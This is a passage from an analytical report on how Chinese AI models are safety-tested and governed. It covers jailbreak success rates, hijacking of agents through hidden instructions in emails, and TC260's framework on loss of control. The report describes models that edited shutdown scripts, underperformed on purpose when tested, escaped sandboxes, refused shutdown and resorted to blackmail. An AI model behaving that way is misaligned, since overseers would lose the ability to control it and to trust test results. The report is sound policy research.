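CAICT's tests come closer to the dangers that worry foreign specialists. According to ChinAI, CAICT tested 15 models in July 2025 for safety in writing and handling code: nine from Qwen, four from GLM and two from DeepSeek.

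| CAICT's rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT released the full results that November. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without changes, according to AI Safety in China. The models refused less than 40 percent of the time when testers used more advanced prompting tricks. They resisted in 53.7 percent of cases when testers gave them existing code and asked for a malicious version.

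CAICT, a state-backed institute, published these serious findings about Chinese models but didn't name the models behind most of the results. Only four of the 15 models were rated low or controllable, so at least five of the nine Qwen models must have been medium or high risk. The totals don't show how DeepSeek's or Zhipu's models were rated, and DeepSeek's two models could be the two worst or among the four best.

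Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it leaves the results almost useless to a business choosing between Qwen and GLM.

CAICT published the results in a 58-page report that also ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and technical maturity. It gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because the harm, though it would be very severe, was unlikely soon. It recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's president had publicly warned about them that summer. CAICT acknowledged that foreign evaluations focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic law and values.

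Its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released on 10 February 2026, narrows this gap on paper. The original benchmark covered content, resistance to attacks and applications. The new version adds tests for AI agents and for industries such as energy and finance, as well as a "frontier safety" category that covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

The tests that CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of its new benchmark, and AI Safety in China found it unclear when CAICT would test the rest and publish the results. There was reason to doubt that it would, because the results it published in 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding, much less than the 2024 benchmark was supposed to cover. Participation is also voluntary, so a developer with a worrying model can decline to take part.

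*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that another institute under MIIT began recruiting companies in July 2026 to help build a separate benchmark. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the filing standard, which the institute helped draft. If the risks are also the same, the new benchmark will produce more evidence on content, privacy and fairness, but little on weapons or loss of control.

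### DeepSeek's unpublished evaluations

DeepSeek is the best example of a company that may have done more than it disclosed. The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025 on its frontier risk evaluation, which covered self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to a repost by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

The evidence is thin because the newspaper relied on unnamed sources, DeepSeek did not comment, and nobody outside the company knows which models it tested or what it found. But the report is plausible. Two months later, the Future of Life Institute looked for evidence of dangerous-capability tests on DeepSeek's R1 and recorded "not mentioned" for every type of risk. If the newspaper was right, DeepSeek had done some testing that the institute's index did not record.

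*DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, by Chang and Hsiao, includes an explanation for the secrecy from Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore non-profit. According to Sun, OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk assessments partly to help them raise money. She said Chinese companies prefer not to disclose risks because a model with a reputation for being risky has trouble winning over regulators and investors in China.

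By November 2026 DeepSeek had become more open about at least one model, V4-Pro. It commissioned an assessment from Concordia AI that covered both subjects DeepSeek had reportedly tested in private the year before. Concordia AI found that V4-Pro could help users find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own, and that it had only a limited ability to copy itself. DeepSeek could have published a summary like this in 2025 without helping attackers.

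### Disclosures in Chinese

Some material is public but easy for foreigners to miss. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, concluded that CAICT's benchmark had shrunk and now dealt largely with hallucinations. He later corrected himself because he had overlooked the tests of coding models. Ding reads Chinese and follows CAICT closely, so less specialised assessors probably miss more.

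The same CAICT report has other results that rarely appear in English. In a joint test with Ant Group, CAICT found that 6 percent of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. This matters because a model can reason through forbidden material and then give a harmless final answer. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to lure it into doing so.

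Companies' own transparency pages contain less. DeepSeek's page, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, is also available in English. It explains how the company trains its models, filters hate speech and pornography from the data, and adds special safety data late in training. It mentions safety assessments and red-teaming but gives no results. The misuse risks it lists include privacy, copyright and discrimination, but not weapons or cyberattacks.

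The page closely matches the filing standard, which requires companies to tell users about a service's limitations, its models and algorithms, and its use of personal information, so DeepSeek may have written it mainly to comply. A foreign assessor who overlooked the page would miss a clear explanation of how DeepSeek works, but the page contains no evidence about how dangerous its models are.

### Do outsiders underrate Chinese safety work?

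Chinese companies probably test for everyday harms more than they disclose. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for about 95 percent of Chinese releases, but any company that filed a public chatbot with regulators should have checked its answers to at least a thousand questions. Some foreign assessors already take such required work into account. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised Chinese companies for practices that domestic rules require, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents.

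Even if the CAC published all the filings, they would probably reveal little about severe risks, because a model could pass every test in the standard and still be very good at breaking into computers. The filings could show that a company filtered its data, that its model rarely produces banned content and that named managers approved the assessment. They could show whether the model can design a pathogen or resist shutdown only if the company had chosen to test for this.

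CAICT's unpublished names and DeepSeek's private evaluations would be more informative, but publishing them could hurt the companies' reputations as easily as help them. Harm is more likely under Sun's explanation, because a company that fears looking risky has the strongest reason to hide its worst results. DeepSeek and Alibaba could also have corrected the record by answering the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, but neither did.

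Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, has said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government", as quoted in ChinAI. Companies may therefore tell officials about dangerous capabilities outside the filing process, and these reports could matter more than any of the material discussed above. They could prompt a quick response inside China, but a foreign hospital that had already downloaded the model would not know about the danger.

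## Outside tests of jailbreaks and misuse

Outsiders can test Chinese models directly, so foreign users don't have to rely on what the companies tell their regulators. Government institutes, non-profits and security companies have tested them repeatedly since 2025. The most detailed published tests cover models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot.

### What an attack success rate measures

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that a model answers when someone tries to get past its safeguards. The rate depends on the requests, the attack, how answers are judged harmful, and whether the developer's filters are running.

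Suppose testers send a model 100 requests for help with weapons and hacking. When they ask directly, it answers 4. One jailbreak gets it to answer 60, and a second gets it to answer another 25. Many of these answers are vague or wrong, and a stricter judge counts only 34 as useful to a criminal. The testers then repeat the attacks on the developer's own service, where a filter blocks all but 5 of the useful answers.

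| What the testers count | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct requests | 4% |
| First jailbreak | 60% |
| Either jailbreak | 85% |
| Either jailbreak, useful answers only | 34% |
| Either jailbreak, useful answers only, filter on | 5% |

A critic could report 85 percent and the company 5 percent, and both would be telling the truth. The most relevant figure for people who download the weights is probably 34 percent, since they can leave out the filter. The results also depend on the questions. If the testers added milder requests, such as how a famous computer virus spread, the model would answer a larger share of the questions without being any more dangerous.

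Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. The US security company Gray Swan reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that a single attempt had a 2.9 percent chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on requests about biological weapons. If each attempt independently had that chance, an attacker would have a 25 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 77 percent chance in 50. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that skilled attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have 10 attempts.

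Filters can make an even bigger difference. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without OpenAI's separate biology filters rarely refused one set of dangerous requests, but every version with full safeguards refused them all. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused the requests even without the filters.

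### Jailbreaks of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models

In early 2025, researchers found that DeepSeek's R1 was highly susceptible to jailbreaks that other leading models at least partly resisted, according to FM magazine's *DeepSeek use comes with significant security risks, research finds*.

The US government published a much larger comparison that September. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek's R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1 against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the US models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

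*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models. These copies lacked any filters that DeepSeek uses on its own service. The missing filters probably don't explain the whole gap, because gpt-oss, one of the four US models, also has open weights. If 8 percent is the average for all four, gpt-oss can't have answered more than 32 percent of the requests.

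FAR.AI, a US non-profit that researches AI safety, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official API, so the results show what a paying customer could get. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every harmful request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism when asked directly. Jailbreaks had a success rate of 98 to 100 percent in every area.

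The researchers tried three attacks, which took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work. The quickest succeeded every time. Someone had already shared it on social media for DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. This is strong evidence of a weak safety process at DeepSeek. Checking a new model against known attacks on the old one is one of the easiest safety tests to run, and DeepSeek either skipped it or released the model even though it failed.

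The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas some jailbreaks degrade a model so much that its answers become useless. The test included no US models, so it doesn't show how much worse DeepSeek was than its rivals. Struppek and colleagues tested V4-Pro in May 2026, three months before its general release, and DeepSeek may have strengthened its safeguards in the meantime.

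FAR.AI got similar results with Moonshot's much newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, which answered 0.3 percent of direct harmful requests but up to 99.4 percent under attack (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). Moonshot had cut training data on hacking to make the model worse at writing exploits. This kind of protection can survive a jailbreak because the model still can't share skills it never learned. However, cutting hacking data does little to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons, where the attacks also worked.

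In July 2026, Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, found weaknesses in two earlier Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Its researchers got both models to explain how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations, according to the BBC story *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026). The story gives no success rate, and Mindgard has a commercial interest in alarming findings.

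Moonshot began an internal review, told the BBC it was discussing the findings with Mindgard, and welcomed outside testing. If the review strengthened K3.1 Pro's safeguards, they were still too weak in FAR.AI's tests, whose results came out in November, about six weeks after the BBC story.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did better. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI gave the model 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking. It also tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported the results of the most effective one. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without the jailbreak.

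CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, which a count of refusals would not show. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

The biology results were worse. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often and in more detail than the US ones. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so some may have been useless to an attacker. Still, GLM-5.2 shows that a Chinese developer can publish a model's weights and also train it to resist common jailbreaks.

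SaferAI, a French non-profit, was more critical of GLM-5.2. It found that the model was only a few months behind leading US models in capability but far behind them in safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Help with hacking

A model may refuse an openly criminal request but do the same work when the request sounds neutral. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public test built around real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model had up to 300 steps to build the most powerful exploit it could for each flaw, and it never refused.

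This result is harder to interpret than a successful jailbreak, because security teams also write exploits to learn which flaws to fix first. Zhipu would lose legitimate customers if it trained GLM-5.2 to refuse all such work. A company could instead monitor users on its own service and ban suspicious accounts.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got similar results with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It had the models attempt 70 short hacking tasks, five times each, and longer attacks on simulated networks. The tests were "largely unimpeded by safeguards", according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates), but too inconsistently to stop the testers.

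Weak safeguards matter more as models become more skilled. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. At the developers' advertised prices, a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro was less capable in these long attacks, but a criminal could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

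UK AISI and CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks.

One test used a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

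| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the 32 steps | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Full attacks completed in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7, for the best two |
| ExploitBench flaws used to run any code the attacker wants | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 on average, so the best Chinese open-weight model had improved considerably in about a month. K3 completed the attack once, which shows that it could sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network without further help after someone had given it initial access. The simulation was easier to attack than a real network because it had no defenders and included a deliberate route for the attacker.

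The table compares the models' skill, not their safety. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed US models with their separate filters switched off to measure their maximum capability, but ordinary customers get them with the filters on. Small differences in skill also warrant some caution, because GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench in this test and 21.4 percent in CAISI's report earlier that month.

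CAISI has tested other Chinese models mainly for capability. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, the most capable Chinese model at the time. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the US frontier but reported no results for that model's safeguards (CAISI, 2026).

### Hijacked agents

Agent hijacking differs from a jailbreak in that the user is the victim rather than the attacker. As CAISI explains, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI agent that reads it follows them instead of doing its job. For example, an assistant asked to summarise a user's inbox might read a malicious message and send the user's passwords to a stranger.

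In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those running on leading US models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. A ratio can exaggerate a small danger. If the US agents failed 1 percent of the time, for example, the R1-0528 agents would fail 12 percent of the time, though even that rate would be good reason for concern to a business that gives an agent access to its email.

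GLM-5.2 was much more resistant. CAISI tried 31 public attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. It also used an automated system that kept searching for new attacks on each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed US ones. The automated test is more realistic because developers can train a model against published attacks, which is also why CAISI has argued that hijacking tests must keep adapting. However, CAISI used only one malicious task in the automated test of GLM-5.2, so the ranking is less certain than the result with public attacks.

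### Whose tests, and which versions

CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and when CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This is a reason to look closely at what CAISI chooses to test and emphasise.

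CAISI's possible wish to discredit Chinese companies is not a strong reason to reject the test results. CAISI also published favourable findings about GLM-5.2, which it would have little reason to do if that were its only aim. UK AISI shared responsibility for the Kimi K3 results, though Britain is a US ally and so not neutral. FAR.AI, which isn't a government body, found V4-Pro at least as easy to jailbreak as CAISI had found R1-0528. Even China's state-backed CAICT rated most of the Chinese models in its coding tests as medium or high risk, according to ChinAI.

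A more serious problem is that CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 compared closed US models, run with the filters that the public gets, with Chinese models run from downloaded weights without any extra filters. The comparison is fair for judging what a criminal can obtain, since a criminal could run the Chinese models the same way, but it's unfair for judging the companies' hosted services. CAISI acknowledges that tests of Zhipu's or DeepSeek's API might give different results.

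The question remains open for Zhipu, but FAR.AI's test largely settles it for DeepSeek, because the attacks still worked through the official API.

Jailbreak tests can also make open-weight models look safer than they are. GLM-5.2's resistance to jailbreaks protects mainly against people who can't or won't retrain it to stop refusing. That group may be quite large when the model is very big. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alex Colville pointed out in ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* that developers can't run it on their own devices and have to use Moonshot's API or another provider.

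Results for hosted models also go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the share of dangerous biology requests refused by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 46 to 74 percent between tests, apparently because Google had added or tightened a filter. The refusal rate of xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5 to about 80 percent within weeks. A downloaded copy of R1-0528 is as vulnerable now as it was in 2025, but CAISI's result is weak evidence about DeepSeek's current service.

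The American and British testers also appear to have relied mainly on English prompts. English prompts suit tests of how the models respond to foreign users, most of whom don't write to them in Chinese. They're less useful for judging how well China's own rules work, because the filing tests push companies to check the answers Chinese users will see. A model might refuse a request in Chinese but accept it in English. DeepSeek has tested R1 in both languages, but outside testers have published much less bilingual testing.

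US models are vulnerable too. By late 2025, UK AISI could bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested, although protection was improving and varied between companies, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. The difference is how much effort an attack takes, and 15 minutes and an old jailbreak were enough for V4-Pro.

Colville attributes the weak safeguards partly to US export controls. He argues that Chinese companies are short of computing power and use what they have to build models instead of testing them. This may be true of safety training that needs a lot of computing power, but trying an old jailbreak on a new model takes hardly any.

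### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI runs the most ambitious Chinese project for tracking these risks, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform regularly runs the same tests on models from 15 developers in China and elsewhere, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, so it can show trends over time.

The platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, a model gets a capability score and a safety score. Capability tests include hacking exercises and questions about laboratory procedures. Safety tests include dangerous requests that the model should refuse, 31 kinds of jailbreak, and a test of honesty. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning sign of loss of control. A Risk Index for each area reflects both scores.

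Such an index can rise because a model is more capable, because its safeguards are weaker, or both. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, the index is the capability score multiplied by the percentage by which the safety score falls short of 100. A model that scores 50 for capability and 80 for safety gets 50 × 20 percent, or 10. If its successor scores 80 for capability and the same for safety, its index is 16, even though its safeguards haven't become worse. If the successor's safety score also drops to 50, its index is 40.

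The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest Risk Index had risen over the previous year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices.

The indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early in the year and then fell in the three misuse areas, but those of Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply in biology. Open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones except in biology, where they scored notably lower. This is some evidence that open release doesn't explain every weakness, since developers can also train closed models badly.

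Most models did poorly on biology, regardless of country. In one test, only 15 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of harmful requests, and 35 percent refused fewer than 20 percent. The jailbreak results were somewhat better, with 40 percent of models scoring above 80 out of 100. Only the Claude and GPT models consistently scored above 80.

By the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss-of-control risks had stagnated, according to the May report in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The finding covers leading models worldwide, so it doesn't show that Chinese companies improved as much as others.

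The improvement is also consistent with FAR.AI's results from the same month. V4-Pro refused all the direct requests, which would give it a good score on many refusal tests, but almost every attack on it succeeded. Developers may have improved the behaviour that standard tests measure without making their models much harder to misuse.

In August, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, compared with earlier increases of 17 to 50 percent over a whole year, and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of this rise may reflect changes in measurement, because Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and new tests or a new formula could change the scores. But models' hacking skills had also grown quickly that summer, as the British and American tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 showed. If capabilities grow faster than safeguards improve,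 the indices will rise even while companies are making progress on safety.

Concordia AI has ties to some of the companies it scores. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia's assessment of V4-Pro, and Tse and colleagues wrote their guide to open-weight models with Zhipu's staff. These ties could make Concordia reluctant to embarrass a partner, although its reports have included unflattering results for Chinese models. The ties also make its warnings harder for Chinese developers to dismiss as motivated by foreign rivalry.

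## Loss of control in the government framework and in company practice

The AI Safety Governance Framework describes loss of control in more detail than China's diplomatic statements do. The standards committee TC260 writes the framework under the CAC's guidance and has published a version every September since 2024.

### How the description changed

TC260 released version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024, during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week, as AI Safety in China reported. The committee wrote that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and could then compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, released a year later, added that a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in AI's intelligence could trigger this. It also introduced a principle called "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to The Straits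 Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), an expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

Developers could do little with these descriptions. They could test for self-replication, for example by giving a model access to a spare server and seeing whether it copies itself. But there is no accepted test for self-awareness, and a company can't prepare a test for a leap that nobody expects.

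Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of loss of control (失控, *shikong*) in Chinese writing on AI. It described two senses of the term, one in which a system stops working according to its rules or people's wishes, and another in which people lose the ability to manage it. A delivery robot that drives into a canal because of a faulty sensor is out of control only in the first sense, because its owner can still switch it off. Version 2.0 also used the term in relation to weapons, warning that people could lose control over dangerous knowledge (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

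TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September, ten days before Xi met Trump in Washington. It describes things that models have already done. To finish a task, a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

| Version | Loss of control as TC260 describes it | When |
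|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | AI gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control | Future |
| 2.0 (2025) | AI gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power after a sudden leap in intelligence | Future |
| 3.0 (2026) | Models evade shutdown, deceive testers and break out of isolation | Already reported |

A box in the new version gives three examples from industry reports. Some models kept working after users told them to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or disguised what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Models also broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

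The second example is especially awkward for regulators. If a developer has promised to keep a model private should it score above 50 on a hacking test, a model capable of passing that threshold could recognise the test, deliberately score 30 and be released to the public. TC260 accepts that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests harder to trust.

In the preface, TC260 adds that AI shows a "self-accelerating" trend, with models improving themselves, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction exceed their ability to predict and control it. This is close to the intelligence explosion that *Qiushi* described two months later. But TC260 asks only for attention and vigilance in the preface, and the framework still describes promoting AI innovation as the first priority.

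### Xi's words and TC260's categories

The framework helps explain what Xi meant in July when he spoke of "inherent and secondary risks". TC260 sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise when people apply it, and secondary effects on society. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), an interview with the law professor Wen Yuheng, traces the inherent category to version 1.0 and the secondary one to version 2.0. Both categories predate Xi's speech, so his wording probably came from the framework or from the officials behind it.

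The "inherent" category covers much more than alignment, including false statements, biased training data, faulty chips and foreign export controls that cut off supplies. On alignment, TC260 writes that a model with too little safety alignment in training can't properly absorb safety rules, and it puts deception and the refusal of instructions in the same category. It lists AI's escape from human control among the secondary risks. DigiChina contributor Rebecca Arcesati had found it unclear whether Chinese leaders worried about alignment as foreign researchers understand it. Version 3.0 makes it more likely that the officials who guided its drafting do, but it is weaker evidence about Xi.

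Xi also influenced TC260. Within two months of his July speech at a diplomatic event, TC260's technical document included almost exactly the measures he had listed. Its principle on preventing loss of control now calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. But the principle doesn't require developers to run any particular test.

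### What version 3.0 adds on agents

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it acts. TC260 divides the risks into four groups, which a travel-booking agent can illustrate:

- Identity and permissions: the agent has access to the whole company account when it needs only the travel budget, and someone steals its login.
- Reasoning and planning: it misunderstands "get me there as cheaply as possible" and cancels a colleague's ticket for the refund.
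- Tools: a booking plugin contains malicious code.
- Memory: an attacker plants a false bank account number, which the agent uses months later.

A developer could address most of these with ordinary cybersecurity. A separate passage on autonomous cyberattacks is more unusual. TC260 warns that an agent with a legitimate goal might break rules, form the intention to attack and act on it without a human telling it to. For instance, an agent completing a sales report might break into a database to get the figures it needs. The committee blames such cases on weak behavioural limits, poor isolation and a lack of real-time monitoring.

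In the best-known example, agents from the US company OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The third example in TC260's box matches this incident, though the box doesn't name a company. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), an AFP story published six days after the framework, reported that agents acting without oversight "would rank very high" among Beijing's concerns.

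Nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese text are an appendix on managing agent risks. It builds on earlier work, including guidelines that the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026. The guidelines tell developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it. They also say users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, a phrase that sounds closer to Tsinghua's first sense than to a struggle for power between humans and machines.

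TC260 also published a 90-page study of agents that lists 11 threats and measures against each. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the study deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also recommends limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. These measures are useful whatever causes an agent to misbehave. An off switch that works on a confused agent may also work on a deceptive one, unless the agent has already disabled it.

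### From advice to standards

The framework isn't legally binding, but Wen expects regulators to use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) similarly describes version 2.0 as a possible preview of standards and regulations.

Li Yangchun, whose research institute helped draft version 3.0, said it combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Spot checks would be a real change if they covered shutdown or deception, because a company could no longer rely on its own favourable result. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, acknowledged in the same report that compliance testing still needed work. The gaps he named were polluted training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components,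 and regular testing of guardrails. His centre helped draft the framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), so he presumably knew about its passages on shutdown and deception, but he did not name either as a gap.

TC260 set up a dedicated AI safety working group, WG9, on 20 March 2026 to turn such ideas into standards. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group, and the laboratory's risk framework already has a red line for loss of control. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a centre that evaluates information technology security.

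Four days after that meeting, TC260 published its priorities for 2026: risk grading for AI applications, assessments of companies' safety capabilities, humanlike chatbots, agents, guardrails, and data protection. The list, as reported by AI Safety in China, doesn't name loss of control. The work on agents could still address it, for example by requiring an agent to stop within a set number of seconds when a user tells it to.

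Risk grading shows how an idea in the framework can develop into a standard. Version 1.0 only mentioned grading AI systems. In version 2.0, TC260 set out five risk levels, from low to "extremely serious", based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reported that the committee was already looking for experts to help write a national standard on grading. Grading then became a priority for 2026, and version 3.0 has an appendix on it.

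Frontier risks have so far received less attention in standards and emergency guidelines. AI Safety in China (2025) reports that TC260 included them in its plans for technical standards in early 2025, but that the first national standards on AI security, finished that spring, dealt with current harms instead. One of these, the filing standard, dropped an earlier draft's passage on deception and self-copying. Guidelines for responding to AI emergencies followed later in 2025. A model that won't shut down would be an obvious topic for them, but they referred to frontier risks only briefly, according to AI Safety in China.

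One explanation is that standards need agreed methods, and methods for measuring deception are immature. Another is that companies will accept a standard on data protection much more readily than one that might stop a release. Version 3.0's concrete examples weaken the first explanation, since a tester can count how often a model edits a shutdown script.

### The CAC's warning and CAICT's ranking

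AI Safety in China reported that by 10 September 2026, a few days before version 3.0 came out, the CAC had also flagged loss of control and the biological risks of AI. Neither subject appears by name in the filing tests, and the warning would carry more weight if the CAC added either one.

CAICT had been much less worried in November 2025, when it gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. It ranked severe risks that today's systems already cause first. It gave data leaks by customer-service chatbots a medium priority because they are likely but less serious, according to AI Safety in China. Only risks such as those from applications still at the experimental stage ranked below loss of control.

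Ranking a data leak above a possible catastrophe is defensible only if likelihood is weighted heavily. Suppose a leak has a 50 percent chance of harming 10,000 people, and loss of control has a 0.1 percent chance of harming a billion. The expected number of victims is 5,000 for the leak and a million for loss of control. CAICT could reply that nobody knows whether the second probability is 0.1 percent or a thousandth of that, and that companies know how to prevent leaks. This is a reasonable argument for spending money on leaks first, but a weak one for postponing loss-of-control tests, which are cheap and would make the probability estimate less speculative.

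The evidence CAICT cited was also changing. In a January 2026 report, its researchers described an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing replacement, resorted to blackmail in up to 84 percent of runs. The misbehaving models they named were all American. However, they also cited research in which reasoning models with 32 billion to 671 billion parameters behaved more safely when they were being tested, and DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters.

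The January report nevertheless welcomed a worldwide shift of attention from "macro risks" to the practical problems that hold industry back. This emphasis is unsurprising because CAICT works closely with companies that want to sell AI. Eight months later, TC260 treated shutdown evasion as a problem in existing models. Under CAICT's method, a risk that has begun to appear should rank higher.

### What developers have taken up

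Few companies have publicly done much about loss of control, though the table may miss private work.

| Developer | Names the risk | Tests for it | Publishes results | Changes training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes, in its December policy | Yes, privately and through Concordia AI | Yes, through Concordia AI | Yes, against reward hacking |
| Zhipu | Indirectly, in a guide its staff co-wrote | Says it tests for deception and autonomy | No public results | No public evidence |
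| Alibaba | No published policy | Some work on models' tendency to misbehave | Some | No public evidence |
| MiniMax | No published policy | Reported an escape from a sandbox | Briefly | No public evidence |
| Moonshot | No published policy | British testers found a sandbox escape | No public results of its own | Only against hacking skills |
| Tencent, ByteDance | No published policy | No public evidence | No | No public evidence |

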